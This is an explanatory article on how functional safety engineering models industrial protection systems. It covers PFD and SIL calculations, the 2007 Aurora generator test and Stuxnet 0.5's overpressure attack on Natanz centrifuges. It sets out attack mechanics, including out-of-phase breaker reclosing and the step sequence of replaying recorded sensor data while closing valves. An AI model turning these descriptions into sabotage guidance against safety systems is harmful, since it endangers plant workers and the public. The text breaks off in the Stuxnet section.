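# Cyberattacks on industrial safety systems, from Stuxnet to Triton

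## How protection systems are designed against random faults

A protection system is automatic equipment that detects a dangerous condition in a factory, refinery or power grid and responds, usually by shutting something down. Engineers designed these systems to deal with breakdowns such as jammed valves, dead sensors and short circuits. Since 2007, a few tests and attacks have targeted the protection systems themselves. In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers in the United States wrecked a generator through its protective relays. Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges there. Attackers tried to disable protective relays during a blackout in Ukraine in 2016. In 2017, investigators found the Triton malware, written to reprogram safety controllers, at a plant in the Middle East. In 2025, attackers disabled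 relays and controllers in Poland.

Functional safety, the engineering discipline behind protection systems, expresses protection as a probability. Engineers calculate this probability by treating faults as random, with parts corroding, sticking and burning out at measurable rates but unpredictable times. The method works well for such faults, but its formulas don't account for someone deliberately trying to make the protection fail.

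### Control and protection in a refinery

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides industrial control equipment into production systems, which run the process, and protection systems, which serve no purpose while everything is normal. Protection systems are meant to detect abnormal conditions and keep them from destroying equipment or endangering people.

Suppose a refinery vessel normally runs at 20 bar and becomes dangerous above 30 (illustrative figures). A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with the target and continually makes small adjustments to a control valve on the feed line. The controller, often called a PLC, is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors or switches. If the control valve jams open, the controller keeps sending the signal to close it, but the valve doesn't move and the pressure climbs.

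A safety instrumented system (SIS) consists of sensors, a logic controller, and valves or switches. It is separate from the normal control system and brings a plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the process industry's standard for these systems, IEC 61511. Its second edition, *Functional Safety* (2016), includes every device from the sensor to the final valve in the SIS.

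In the refinery, the SIS has its own pressure sensor, controller and shut-off valve on the feed line. When the sensor reads 25 bar, the controller cuts the current to a solenoid valve. The solenoid valve lets the air out of the shut-off valve's actuator, a spring pushes the shut-off valve closed, and the feed stops. An automatic shutdown by a protection system is called a trip. An event in which the protection system is needed, here the jammed control valve, is called a demand. After the trip, the shut-off valve stays closed until somebody resets it. The first edition of the standard, IEC's *Functional Safety* (2003), also requires a manual means of shutdown that works without the logic controller, such as an emergency stop button, unless the plant's own specification rules otherwise.

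The controller cuts a current instead of switching one on so that the design is fail-safe, meaning that a detected internal fault leads to the safe state, usually a trip. If a wire breaks or an air hose bursts, a spring-closed valve shuts, just as it would on a real demand. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends this arrangement in its guidance to chemical plants and adds that actuators are frequently the least reliable part of the chain.

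Some faults still stay hidden. A shut-off valve that has corroded in the open position looks healthy until it has to close. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures, which may cause an unnecessary trip, from dangerous failures, which may stop the SIS from acting. A dangerous failure that the equipment's self-checks miss is classed as undetected, and it can remain for months. To find these failures, technicians carry out proof tests at fixed intervals, in which they operate the equipment and repair any faults they find. The chance that an undetected fault is present keeps rising between tests.

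### Probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average chance, over the interval between proof tests, that a protection system does not act when a demand occurs. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, also describe the PFD as the fraction of time the protection is out of action, which is perhaps easier to picture. They recommend the measure for systems that face less than one demand a year and work independently of normal control.

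The standards sort the required PFD into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SIL). The bands below are from *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from the 61508 Association, a cross-industry group named after the parent standard IEC 61508. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD.

| Level | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
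| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A SIL 3 function therefore misses fewer than one demand in a thousand. HSE typically assumes that a human operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in ten, or one in a hundred where the designers have taken exceptional care. SIL 4 is rare in the process industry, and IEC advises engineers who find they need it to consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection.

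A PFD covers only random hardware failures, which come from wear and other degradation. IEC separates these from systematic failures, which follow from a definite cause such as a mistake in the specification or the program. Because a plant contains many parts that degrade in different ways, random failures occur at predictable rates but unpredictable times, so engineers can quantify them. They can't do the same for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict. The standard addresses those through reviews, testing and control of changes. A note under the definition, presumably written for test engineers, adds that one can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause.

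### A worked example

A channel is a piece or chain of equipment that can do its job without help from other channels. In this example, a single channel has dangerous undetected failures at a rate of $\lambda = 0.000002$ per hour, or two per million hours. Technicians test it once a year, so the test interval is $\tau = 8760$ hours. Lundteigen and Rausand use these values to show how rarely anyone sees such a failure. On average, about 56 yearly tests go by before one reveals a failure. Technicians at a site with 25 such channels would find one roughly every second year.

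The chance that the channel has failed by time $t$ after its last test is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which for small values is very nearly $\lambda t$. It climbs in a straight line from zero to $\lambda\tau = 0.0175$ just before the next test, so the average is half of that:

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2} = \frac{0.000002 \times 8760}{2} \approx 0.0088$$

This lies in the SIL 2 band. It means that the plant is without protection for about 77 hours a year, averaged over many years, and nobody knows when those hours occur. Testing every six months would halve the figure.

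Redundancy does much more. In two-out-of-three voting, three channels do the same job and the majority decides, so that two healthy channels outvote a faulty one. (The Triconex controllers that Triton targeted vote internally: according to Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an industrial security company's analysis, three processors run the same logic, and the controller drops any one that disagrees with the other two.) The arrangement fails only when two channels are dead at once. There are three possible pairs, each with a chance of about $(\lambda t)^2$, so the chance at time $t$ is $3(\lambda t)^2$. Averaged over the interval, that becomes

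$$\text{PFD} = (\lambda\tau)^2 = 0.0175^2 \approx 0.0003$$

or almost thirty times better than the single channel.

Two channels, either of which can trip the plant, would have an even lower average probability of failing on demand, $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, or about 0.0001. But a false alarm in either channel would then shut down the refinery, which loses production and brings the hazards of a restart. Voting is appealing in good part because it tolerates one faulty channel, whether that channel fails to trip or trips needlessly.

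All this supposes that the three channels fail separately. A common-cause failure is one event that makes several redundant channels fail together, for instance when a technician miscalibrates all three sensors on the same afternoon. The usual model assigns a share $\beta$ of the failure rate to such events and treats them as one extra component on which all three channels depend:

$$\text{PFD} = \big((1-\beta)\lambda\tau\big)^2 + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

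With $\beta$ at 5%, the sum is $0.00028 + 0.00044 \approx 0.0007$. That is still SIL 3, but failures with a shared cause now account for about three fifths of the total, although they make up only one in twenty failures.

What a plant manager wants to know is how often something bad will happen. As Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020), in *Cyber LOPA*, set out, the expected number of hazardous events per year is the number of demands per year times the probability that the protection fails:

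$$\text{unprotected events per year} = 0.1 \times 0.0007 \approx 0.00007$$

With one demand every ten years, that means one unprotected event in about 14,000 years. The demand rate is in line with IEC's rule that engineers may not assume an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. The yearly test also fits HSE's rule of thumb that the test interval should be about a tenth of the time between demands.

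| Arrangement | PFD | Level | Years between unprotected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | 1,100 |
| Two-out-of-three, independent | 0.0003 | SIL 3 | 33,000 |
| Two-out-of-three, 5% common cause | 0.0007 | SIL 3 | 14,000 |
| Two-out-of-three, 15% common cause | 0.0015 | SIL 2 | 6,500 |

The last row is included because 5% may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures they found into independent and common-cause failures. They proposed common-cause shares of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's 2013 handbook. For pressure sensors and similar instruments, they proposed 15% instead of 6%. The counts varied greatly between installations, and some had recorded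 no common-cause failures for certain equipment, so a plant should not take 15% as its own figure. Even so, changing this one estimated parameter lowers the system in this example by a whole safety level.

A complete safety function has a sensor, a logic and a valve part, and engineers add the PFDs of the parts to get the total, as long as each is small. The 61508 Association works through a case much like the refinery vessel, with three voting pressure sensors, a redundant logic controller and two shut-off valves, either of which is enough on its own. The sensors contribute 0.00024, the logic controller 0.000002 and the valves 0.00105, for a total of about 0.0013. The valves account for four fifths of this total, and the logic controller, which holds the program, accounts for less than a five-hundredth.

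Protection also depends on how many hidden faults the proof tests find. According to HSE, tests can miss faults because some components cannot survive a test, others are out of reach while the process runs, or the test method is inadequate. When the Association assumed that tests miss 10% of the hidden faults in the sensors and 15% in the valves, the risk reduction factor in its example fell from 717 to 295.

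### What the figure assumes

The 14,000 years rest on assumptions that are reasonable for accidental faults. There are five that matter here.

- Failures arise at a stable rate. The formula $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ describes equipment that does not age, so that a nine-year-old sensor is no likelier to fail in the next hour than a new one, and it supposes that each proof test leaves the channel as good as new. Real equipment wears, of course. But maintenance records from the past decade are a fair guide to next year as long as the causes of failure stay the same.
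- Channels and protective layers fail mostly independently. The common-cause share relaxes this for channels. Between layers, the usual method is to multiply: if a relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 stands behind the SIS, the 14,000 years become 1.4 million. Tantawy and colleagues accept the multiplication for physical faults, since plants do keep the sensors, power supplies and valves of the two systems apart. Many plants nevertheless run a data link between the control system and the SIS, and once cyberattacks count as a cause of failure, that link breaks the independence.
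- Sensors err but do not deceive. A sensor can go dead, drift or freeze at its last value. Voting catches this if the other two sensors are sound, and HSE also suggests comparing the SIS reading with the control system's reading of the same quantity. Both checks work because an accidental error will rarely agree with independent measurements.
- The program stays as tested. In the data that The 61508 Association uses, the logic controller's processor has about five dangerous undetected failures per billion hours, or one in some 23,000 years. That number describes circuits. Whether the instructions in memory are still the ones that the engineers tested is a matter for passwords, key switches and change procedures, and the sum contains no probability for those.
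- Demands do not coincide with failures by design. Multiplying the demand rate by the average PFD is correct only if demands arrive at moments that have nothing to do with the state of the protection. IEC does warn of one exception. If control and protection use similar equipment, a single cause may both create the demand and disable the response. Engineers have to check for that, but what they are checking for is still a coincidence.

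Protection on power grids follows the same reasoning with different hardware. A protective relay monitors an electrical circuit and opens a circuit breaker when it detects a fault. Instrument transformers, which scale the current and voltage down to measurable levels, correspond to the pressure sensor, the relay to the logic controller, and the breaker to the shut-off valve. The breaker usually opens within a fraction of a second. Modern relays are small computers with adjustable settings and network connections. Engineers commonly install a backup relay behind the first, on the expectation that the two will not fail together. Unlike the refinery's valve, a breaker also disconnects a line or a generator from the rest of the grid when it opens, so a needless trip can itself cause harm.

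Pavlovic and Seidel (2025), in the textbook *Security Science (SecSci)*, describe ordinary engineering as a conditional guarantee that a system does its job if its environment meets certain assumptions. They say security differs because the environment actively works to make those assumptions false. An intelligent attacker could do this to every item on the list above. Past failure rates would be of little use in predicting an intrusion that happens once, by a method that did not exist when the engineers collected the data. Three identical channels would share any weakness the intruder found in one of them, and a network link could carry the attack from the control system into the protection behind it. The attacker could choose false sensor readings that agree with one another. The attacker could also change the program the day after a proof test and have it still return normal answers to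 routine checks. With access to both systems, an attacker could disable the protection first and then create the demand for it, when the chance that the protection fails would be close to 1 rather than the yearly average of 0.0007.

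## The 2007 Aurora test: a generator wrecked through its protective relays

In March 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by opening and closing a circuit breaker at the wrong moments. They operated the breaker through a protective relay, a device meant to guard the grid. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid for the test, which became known as Aurora.

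Perry Pederson, who ran the department's control system security programme, wanted a demonstration that would persuade policymakers with no technical background. In Langner's *Aurora revisited by its original project lead* (2014), Pederson recalls that people who understood the physics expected to destroy the machine. Joe Weiss, a control systems engineer who later worked on remedies, writes in Control Global's *Not all cyberattacks are malware incidents* (2020) that earlier hacking demonstrations had failed to impress industry executives. The new test was meant to show that an attacker could break machinery using equipment already on site, without malicious software.

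The generator was rated at 3.8 MVA, according to GE's *Aurora Vulnerability Mitigation Techniques using UR Technology* (2015), roughly enough for a couple of thousand American homes. It weighed 27 tons. The test cost $2.8 million and lasted three minutes, according to Computerworld's *New docs show DHS was more worried about critical infrastructure flaw* (2014). Those three minutes included pauses for the team to check the damage and follow safety procedures. The article draws on some 840 pages that DHS released by mistake in response to a request for files on an unrelated attack on Google, also called Aurora.

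*Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability* (Zeller, 2011) describes the video of the test. The machine jolts visibly, small pieces fly off the coupling between engine and generator, and white smoke fills the room after more than a dozen hits. Instruments reportedly recorded torques of up to five times normal. The engine was beyond repair and was scrapped. According to Weiss in Control Global's *18 years later* (2025), the test damaged 14 of the engine's 16 cylinders and destroyed the coupling. Monitors on the surrounding grid showed no noticeable effect.

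### Why a badly timed reconnection twists the shaft

All the generators on a grid turn in step, so in North America their voltages rise and fall together 60 times a second. An engine or turbine pushes each generator's rotor forward, and the electrical load holds it back by the same amount. When a breaker cuts the generator off, the load disappears at once, but the engine keeps pushing until its governor reduces the fuel, which takes seconds. The surplus power speeds up the rotor, and it runs ahead of the grid.

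EPRI's *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), from the American utilities' research institute, gives an example. A generator rated at 800 MVA is delivering 400 MW when the breaker opens. Its inertia constant $H$, which measures how hard the rotor is to speed up, is 5 seconds. The frequency then rises at

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{(P_\text{in}-P_\text{out})\,f}{2HS} = \frac{400 \times 60}{2 \times 5 \times 800} = 3 \text{ Hz per second}$$

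The angle by which the generator leads the grid grows with the square of time. It is only 34 degrees after a quarter of a second but passes 120 degrees just before half a second.

If the breaker closes now, the grid, which is far larger than any one generator, pulls the rotor back into line. A very large current flows, and the shaft has to absorb the resulting twist. The DHS papers compare this to shifting a car into reverse on the highway. Nagpal, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro*, estimate the peak torque, as a multiple of the generator's rated torque, from the angle $\delta$ at the moment of closing:

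$$T \approx \frac{V^2}{X}\left(\sin\delta + 2\sin\frac{\delta}{2}\right)$$

$V$ is the voltage, normally 1 in these units, and $X$ is the combined electrical reactance of the generator, its transformer and the grid. For the large hydroelectric generator in their paper, $X$ is about 0.375. Closing at 10 degrees, which the standards treat as acceptable, gives a torque of 0.9, slightly below what the shaft carries at full output. At 34 degrees the torque is 3. It reaches its maximum of 6.9 at 120 degrees and falls to 5.3 at 180 degrees, where the current is highest. According to a generator standard that EPRI quotes, closing at 120 or 180 degrees may require rewinding the stator or extensively repairing the rotor.

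### The gap in ordinary protection

Power engineers have long known about this danger. Their usual safeguard is the synchronism check, a relay function that compares the voltages on the two sides of an open breaker and blocks closing unless they match in size, frequency and phase. Zeller says a modern relay recognises a mismatch within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second.

The check protects only the breaker it supervises. If an attacker opens a breaker at a substation down the line, the breaker at the generator stays closed, so the check there measures the same voltage on both sides and detects no problem. EPRI calculates that, where one line connects the generator to the grid, the torque is the same whichever breaker along it recloses. Some of those breakers are in unmanned substations that are easier to get into than a power plant.

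Most of the generator's other protective functions are too slow or detect other conditions. In *Myth or Reality*, Zeller (2010) reviews 14 standard functions and expects ten of them not to operate in an Aurora attack. Overcurrent protection, for example, cannot react until the breaker has closed and the shaft has absorbed the shock. The function that detects a generator slipping out of step waits three seconds. The over-frequency function may respond, depending on its settings, but in EPRI's example a typical one needs 0.4 seconds, and by then the angle is 86 degrees.

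Engineers chose these delays because a relay has to average several samples to tell a real change from a bad measurement, and because frequency and voltage wander briefly whenever a large load switches or a fault occurs elsewhere. If every generator disconnected at each disturbance, a small one could grow into a blackout, so the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets the industry's reliability standards, requires generator relays to tolerate short excursions. Zeller estimates that traditional protection acts after about 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second. This is a sensible compromise for protecting against accidents, because few of them consist of a disconnection followed a fraction of a second later by a reconnection at a harmful angle, but an attacker can produce that sequence deliberately and repeat it as often as needed.

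### Disputes over the test

Accounts differ on whether a synchronism check was working during the test. Zeller, whose employer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories makes protective relays, writes that the relay had one and that the team disabled it as part of the simulated attack. Zeller adds that the set-up lacked vibration switches and an overspeed limit on the engine. GE, which also makes relays, says the test ran without a synchronism check, on the assumption that attackers had hacked it. Weiss and three co-authors reject this in Power Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don’t) About the AURORA Vulnerability* (2013). They say that relay experts planned the test to reflect real conditions and disabled nothing. In 2020 Weiss cited the person who designed and performed the test as saying that the team had neither hacked the relays nor bypassed any protection.

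A fast check on the breaker would have prevented it from closing at a damaging angle. If Weiss is right, the check must have been somewhere else on the system or too slow. Basler Electric (2024), another relay maker, explains that older, electromechanical checks may not block reclosing quickly enough after a breaker opens. But Basler was working from public documents 17 years after the test, and could offer only a diagram of the set-up that "may have been used".

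Both sides have an interest in whether the attackers had to switch off a safeguard. If they did, the relays that Schweitzer sells were adequate and utilities mainly needed to secure them. If they did not, the standard arrangement leaves a gap in protection, as Weiss and the co-authors argued while they were working on a programme to install additional devices. The physics is the same in either case. Weiss had better access to the people who ran the test, though Zeller's account of the equipment is more specific.

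Weiss also disagrees with the journalist Andy Greenberg, who wrote in *Wired* and in the book *Sandworm* that 30 lines of code destroyed the generator. Weiss says it took none. Nobody added software to the relay, which could not have accepted any, and the team used a laptop to reclose the breaker at the chosen angle. They may both be right if the 30 lines were a script on the laptop that sent the open and close orders. Either way, a scan for malicious software on the relay would have found nothing.

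A more important question is how hard the attack would be outside a laboratory. CNN showed the video in September 2007 and reported that people familiar with the experiment said the same method could work against the huge generators that supply the country's power. Zeller called the coverage sensational. An intruder would need to know the local network well enough to pick the right breaker, get into a communications channel, and have the relay's passwords. The relay would also normally alert the control room when someone logged in to change its programming. Pederson calls the hack "fairly trivial" for someone with the engineering background and access to substation equipment. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Pederson assumes access, which is most of what Zeller says is difficult.

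In October 2025, Weiss, Mike Swearingen and Bret Michael argued in IEEE's *Computer* magazine that the gap remains. There is little evidence that anyone has exploited it. Weiss's examples include burnt-out cooling motors at an American data centre and a wrecked turbine at an Iranian power plant. Weiss concedes that nobody knows whether the first case was malicious, and has also called the second unclear.

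### Remedies

EPRI and Zeller both favour a synchronism check on every breaker that could separate the generator from the grid, covering every way of closing the breaker, including manual switches. Engineers can also delay reclosing. In EPRI's example, a wait of about two seconds would give the over-frequency protection time to take the generator offline. The delay is inexpensive, but it has to apply to all parallel breakers, or one could open the circuit and another close it. It interferes with automatic reclosing, which utilities use to restore lines after temporary faults such as lightning strikes.

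These measures fail if the attacker can reprogram the relay that carries them out. Zeller, GE and Basler therefore all suggest adding a second relay with no network connection, so that the breaker can close only if both relays permit it. GE also suggests giving the second relay its own password and putting it in a separate locked room. This redundancy protects against common-cause failure, because an intruder who controls the first relay over the network has no route to the second. The drawback is that an isolated relay can't report its own faults remotely. According to Basler, immediate remote reporting of relay faults has made protection more reliable for over 20 years.

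Another approach is to detect the separation and disconnect the generator before the attacker can reclose the breaker. EPRI rated several methods by speed, security (not tripping needlessly) and dependability (tripping when necessary). The times below are converted from EPRI's figures, which are in cycles.

| What the method measures | Time to react (seconds) | Security | Dependability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
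| Sudden jump in voltage angle | 0.02 | Low | High | Low |
| Rate of change of frequency | 0.10 to 0.17 | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Rate of change and estimated angle | 0.03 | High | Medium | Medium |
| Synchronised measurements across the grid | 0.17 | High | High | High |

Salmon, Zeller and colleagues had proposed another scheme in *Mitigating the Aurora Vulnerability With Existing Technology* (2009). It combines the frequency with its rate of change, so engineers can make it sensitive with little risk that it will trip at every jump in load. According to EPRI, the scheme reacts in five cycles, or 0.08 seconds, during which the generator in EPRI's example would drift only about 4 degrees. GE simulated a scheme that uses only the rate of change. At its most sensitive setting, the relay waited 0.2 seconds before tripping, to avoid reacting to ordinary load changes. In the simulation, opening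 and reclosing the breaker within a quarter of a second could bring the shaft torque close to or beyond the machine's limit.

Detection is hardest when the generator produces about as much power as the load left connected to it consumes. The generator then keeps running at nearly the same speed after the breaker opens, so a relay that measures only local voltage and frequency has little to detect. The angle between the generator's voltage and the grid's also grows slowly, so a quick reconnection does no harm, but an attacker who waits can still reach a dangerous angle. A fixed closing delay doesn't prevent this, but a synchronism check at the open breaker does. Wide-area measurement, which compares time-stamped voltage angles from different parts of the grid, can also prevent it in principle, but it needs fast communication links and a central controller. EPRI doubts that it will always be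 quick enough, and the links give an attacker something else to interfere with.

Two manufacturers sold relays with dedicated Aurora protection by 2013. According to Pederson, the Defense Department and a private company took one of these relays, the Rotating Equipment Isolation Device, from idea to commercial product in months. Power Magazine priced such devices at less than a few thousand dollars each and considered a hardware fix the only way to close the gap. Zeller was more cautious because every extra device that can trip a generator can also trip it by mistake. EPRI found no detection method that would work in every case without needless trips.

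### What utilities did

NERC sent the industry a first advisory in June 2007 and a recommendation in October 2010. EPRI says the recommendation went to nearly 1,900 power companies and generator owners. They had to report progress every six months until they had dealt with the problem, but they didn't have to adopt any particular remedy. The 2007 advisory told companies to classify digital relays that could endanger important rotating machines as critical cyber assets, which brought additional rules and audits. Power Magazine suggests this may have discouraged companies from installing the new devices.

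Only two utilities were carrying out a hardware programme as of 2013, according to the same article, which staff from both helped write. That figure doesn't cover companies that added synchronism checks or closing delays to relays they already owned, and no public count of those seems to exist. Indirect evidence isn't encouraging. In 2013, Representatives Edward Markey and Henry Waxman questioned more than 150 utilities about grid security generally. The resulting report, from the Office of Senator Markey, found that most of those that answered the relevant question had implemented none of NERC's voluntary cybersecurity measures. EPRI had noted in 2011 that most protection staff at utilities knew little about Aurora.

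Peterson (2014), a control system security specialist, regards the test as a lost opportunity for a different reason. He argues that officials let Congress treat Aurora as a single defect to be fixed, when the underlying problem was equipment that accepted commands from anyone with access to it. A demonstration in 2016 supports this view. The security company Mission Secure bought a modern Schweitzer relay, the SEL-751A, and gave it to a team with no experience of protective relays. Weiss reports that the team soon had full control of it. At a conference, Mission Secure showed that it could lock out the operators, stop the relay from tripping and disable the manual override buttons. The SEL-751A was one of the two products that Power Magazine had listed as protection against Aurora. The demonstration was criticised, although a substation manager who knew these relays had helped to keep the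 scenarios realistic.

### The same event by accident

In December 2021, staff at the Canadian utility BC Hydro twice connected a 526 MVA hydroelectric generator to the grid 180 degrees out of phase. Nagpal and colleagues found that an installer had wired a small voltage transformer backwards during a refurbishment, following the layout in a drawing instead of the terminal labels. The automatic synchroniser, the dial operators watch when synchronising by hand, and the synchronism check all took their signal from that transformer, so all three indicated that the voltages were in phase when they were exactly opposed.

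A commissioning test should have caught the mistake. The worker did not write down the readings from one side of the transformer. Whoever typed up the official report used the previous generator's report as a template, so the fields for the missing readings already contained perfect values, and the report passed review.

On 3 December the automatic equipment closed the breaker, and a neighbouring generator tripped. The crew found an error in that generator's governor program and assumed it was the cause. They also suspected that the breaker had closed at a slightly bad angle, so on 7 December they synchronised by hand to get a smoother connection. The current peaked at 232,000 amperes, and the generator ran as a motor for a few seconds. Several protective functions registered the disturbance, but none tripped. The crew went on to run a 30-hour test and looked at the recordings only afterwards.

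The recordings from the second closing showed a torque of about four times the rated value, compared with 2.3 times at a similar generator during a lightning fault in 2018. Inspections found no damage, though the engineers could not say how much of the machine's working life the two events used up. The Idaho generator was much smaller, so the two outcomes aren't directly comparable. But BC Hydro's generator went through one such closing on each of two days, and the crew stopped to investigate when they suspected a problem, whereas the Idaho team continued until the machine failed.

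Nagpal and colleagues note that out-of-phase closings are more common than many of the faults that generators are protected against. BC Hydro had used a scheme to protect against them for at least 20 years, but it was active only when staff synchronised through the generator's own breaker, and on both days they used a different one. The synchronism check worked properly both times, but one of the two voltages it compared reached it inverted.

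## Stuxnet's first version: false sensor readings in the Natanz protection system

The first version of Stuxnet attacked centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. It closed valves and let the gas pressure rise while feeding old, normal sensor readings to the system that protected the centrifuges. The false readings were deliberate, unlike those at BC Hydro, where one wiring mistake gave three safeguards the same false signal. Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from the security company Symantec, which analysed the code, and from Langner, a German control system security consultant who studied the code alongside photographs and television footage of the plant.

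### How Iran kept unreliable centrifuges running

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs need. To raise that share, centrifuges at Natanz spin uranium hexafluoride gas in tall, thin rotors at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. Heavier molecules collect at the wall, which leaves the gas nearer the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in stages. Each stage passes its enriched gas (the product) forward and its depleted gas (the tails) back. The complete chain is called a cascade. At Natanz a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and fresh gas entered at stage 10, which had 24 centrifuges, more than any other.

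Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) note in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that IR-1s often broke. Langner thinks Iran lowered the gas pressure to protect the rotors, which would help explain why the machines were at best half as efficient as they could have been. Iran could still build centrifuges faster than they failed, but it was harder to keep a cascade running while machines in it kept breaking.

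*Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) explains that when a centrifuge breaks, most of the rotor's energy turns into heat, and a pulse of hot gas can travel down the cascade and destroy other machines. Each centrifuge at Natanz therefore had a vibration sensor and three isolation valves, one on each of its feed, product and tails pipes. When a rotor began to vibrate dangerously, the protection system closed all three valves within milliseconds. Technicians could then replace the machine while the rest of the cascade kept working. Control room screens showed running centrifuges as green dots and isolated ones as grey dots. In an official photograph of President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008, the screen nearest the camera shows two grey dots.

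Isolating centrifuges created a second problem, because the pressure in a stage rose if several of its machines were out of service at once. Centrifuges run close to a vacuum, and even a moderate rise in pressure pushes more gas into the rotor and puts more stress on its wall. At room temperature and about 100 millibar, the gas turns solid. Iran therefore fitted every stage with an exhaust valve. A small, dedicated pressure controller opened the valve when the pressure passed a limit and closed it when the pressure returned to normal. The surplus gas went into the dump system, which other enrichment plants reserve for emptying a cascade in an emergency.

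Langner concludes, partly from photographs, that Iran could not have sustained enrichment without this protection system. A photograph of a cascade at Urenco, the European company whose design Khan copied, shows no valves, sensors or signal cables. The hall at Natanz is full of them, and *Stuxnet und die Folgen* (Langner, 2017), a revised German edition of the analysis, attributes nearly all the visible automation to the protection system. The conclusion is consistent with the way the centrifuges broke, though photographs can't prove that the plant would have failed without the system.

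The protection system at Natanz dealt with failures all the time so that the process could continue, whereas a refinery's safety instrumented system waits for a rare demand and then shuts the process down. Because demands on the Natanz system were so frequent, probability of failure on demand would have been the wrong measure for it, and there is no sign that anyone gave it a safety integrity level. Langner distinguishes protection systems, which guard equipment, from safety systems, which guard people. Regulators often require safety systems, and these have extra provisions for redundancy and program integrity.

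The attack is therefore no evidence of how a certified SIS would have performed. Langner expects it would have done no better. The German edition describes how an attacker could cause a reactor meltdown without touching the safety system, by making all the feedwater preheaters fail at once. The safety engineers had considered such a simultaneous failure too unlikely to plan for.

### Dating the first version

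In November 2007 someone uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a public malware scanning service. Nobody recognised it as an attack on a uranium plant until McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at Symantec, in *Stuxnet 0.5* (2013), identified it as the oldest known version of Stuxnet. The version number comes from the file itself. The attackers had registered its control servers in November 2005, so preparations had begun by then. Most of the code has creation dates of about 2001, which McDonald and colleagues disregard. The software stopped contacting the servers after 11 January 2009 and stopped spreading after 4 July 2009.

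The 2009 dates limit only the software's spread, so the attack could continue after them. According to Langner, the attackers had no way to switch off malicious code that was already in a controller.

Langner also uses the history of Iran's negotiations and technical troubles to estimate that Iran developed its fine pressure control between 2003 and 2006. If he is right, the attackers were preparing while Iran was still working on the system or had just finished it.

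Analysts knew the outline of the overpressure attack before they found this file. The version of Stuxnet discovered in 2010 attacked the rotors' speed instead, but it also contained an unfinished, disabled copy of the earlier routine. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* said the company could not be definite about the routine's purpose because the copy was unfinished and disabled. Langner examined the data in the code instead of the instructions, and Langner's *417 data structures cascade structure reported damage* (2010) identified the 984 stored inputs as six groups of 164, corresponding to six cascades.

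A second match involved the distribution of centrifuges within a cascade. In 2006 the head of Iran's nuclear programme, Gholam Reza Aqazadeh, said on television that a cascade had 15 stages, and scientists used this and other details to calculate the best distribution of centrifuges across them. Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) found that a table in the code was roughly the mirror image of that distribution, as if the attackers had numbered the stages from the other end. Together, the two matches make it very unlikely that the routine was meant for another kind of plant.

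### The overpressure attack

Version 0.5 spread in the project files that engineers use to program Siemens controllers and can carry between computers on USB sticks. Once on an engineering workstation, it read the engineers' labels for the plant's valves and sensors. If these matched the layout of Natanz, it chose the six best-matching cascades out of a possible 18 and added its own program to the controller.

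A controller's program usually reads sensor values from a table in memory, which the operating system keeps updating with signals from the sensors. The program writes its commands into a second table, and the operating system passes them on to the valves. Stuxnet switched off this automatic copying and did it itself, so it could control which sensor values the program received and which commands took effect. Most of the time it copied everything unchanged, and the plant ran as usual. Langner stresses that this relied on an intended feature of the product, useful for simulation, and not on a programming error that Siemens could have patched.

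McDonald and colleagues reconstructed the sequence from the code:

1. The software waited until enrichment was steady, which could take about 30 days. Among other conditions, one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297.
2. It recorded the sensor readings once a second, 21 times.
3. It began replaying the recording and closed the isolation valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade. It also briefly opened valves at one end of a single cascade to obtain a genuine low-pressure reading for later use in the replay.
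4. It waited until the pressure near the feed stage was more than five times the expected value, or until a time limit of about two hours ran out.
5. It opened nearly all of a second group of valves, which the researchers call auxiliary valves, and waited about three minutes.
6. It continued the replay for another seven minutes and blocked any changes to the valves. Then it returned to the first step.

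The table, condensed from their figures, shows where the isolated centrifuges were.

| Stages | Centrifuges | Isolated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 to 9 | 76 | 57 |
| 10 (feed) | 24 | 0 |
| 11 to 13 | 48 | 37 |
| 14 and 15 | 12 | 12 |
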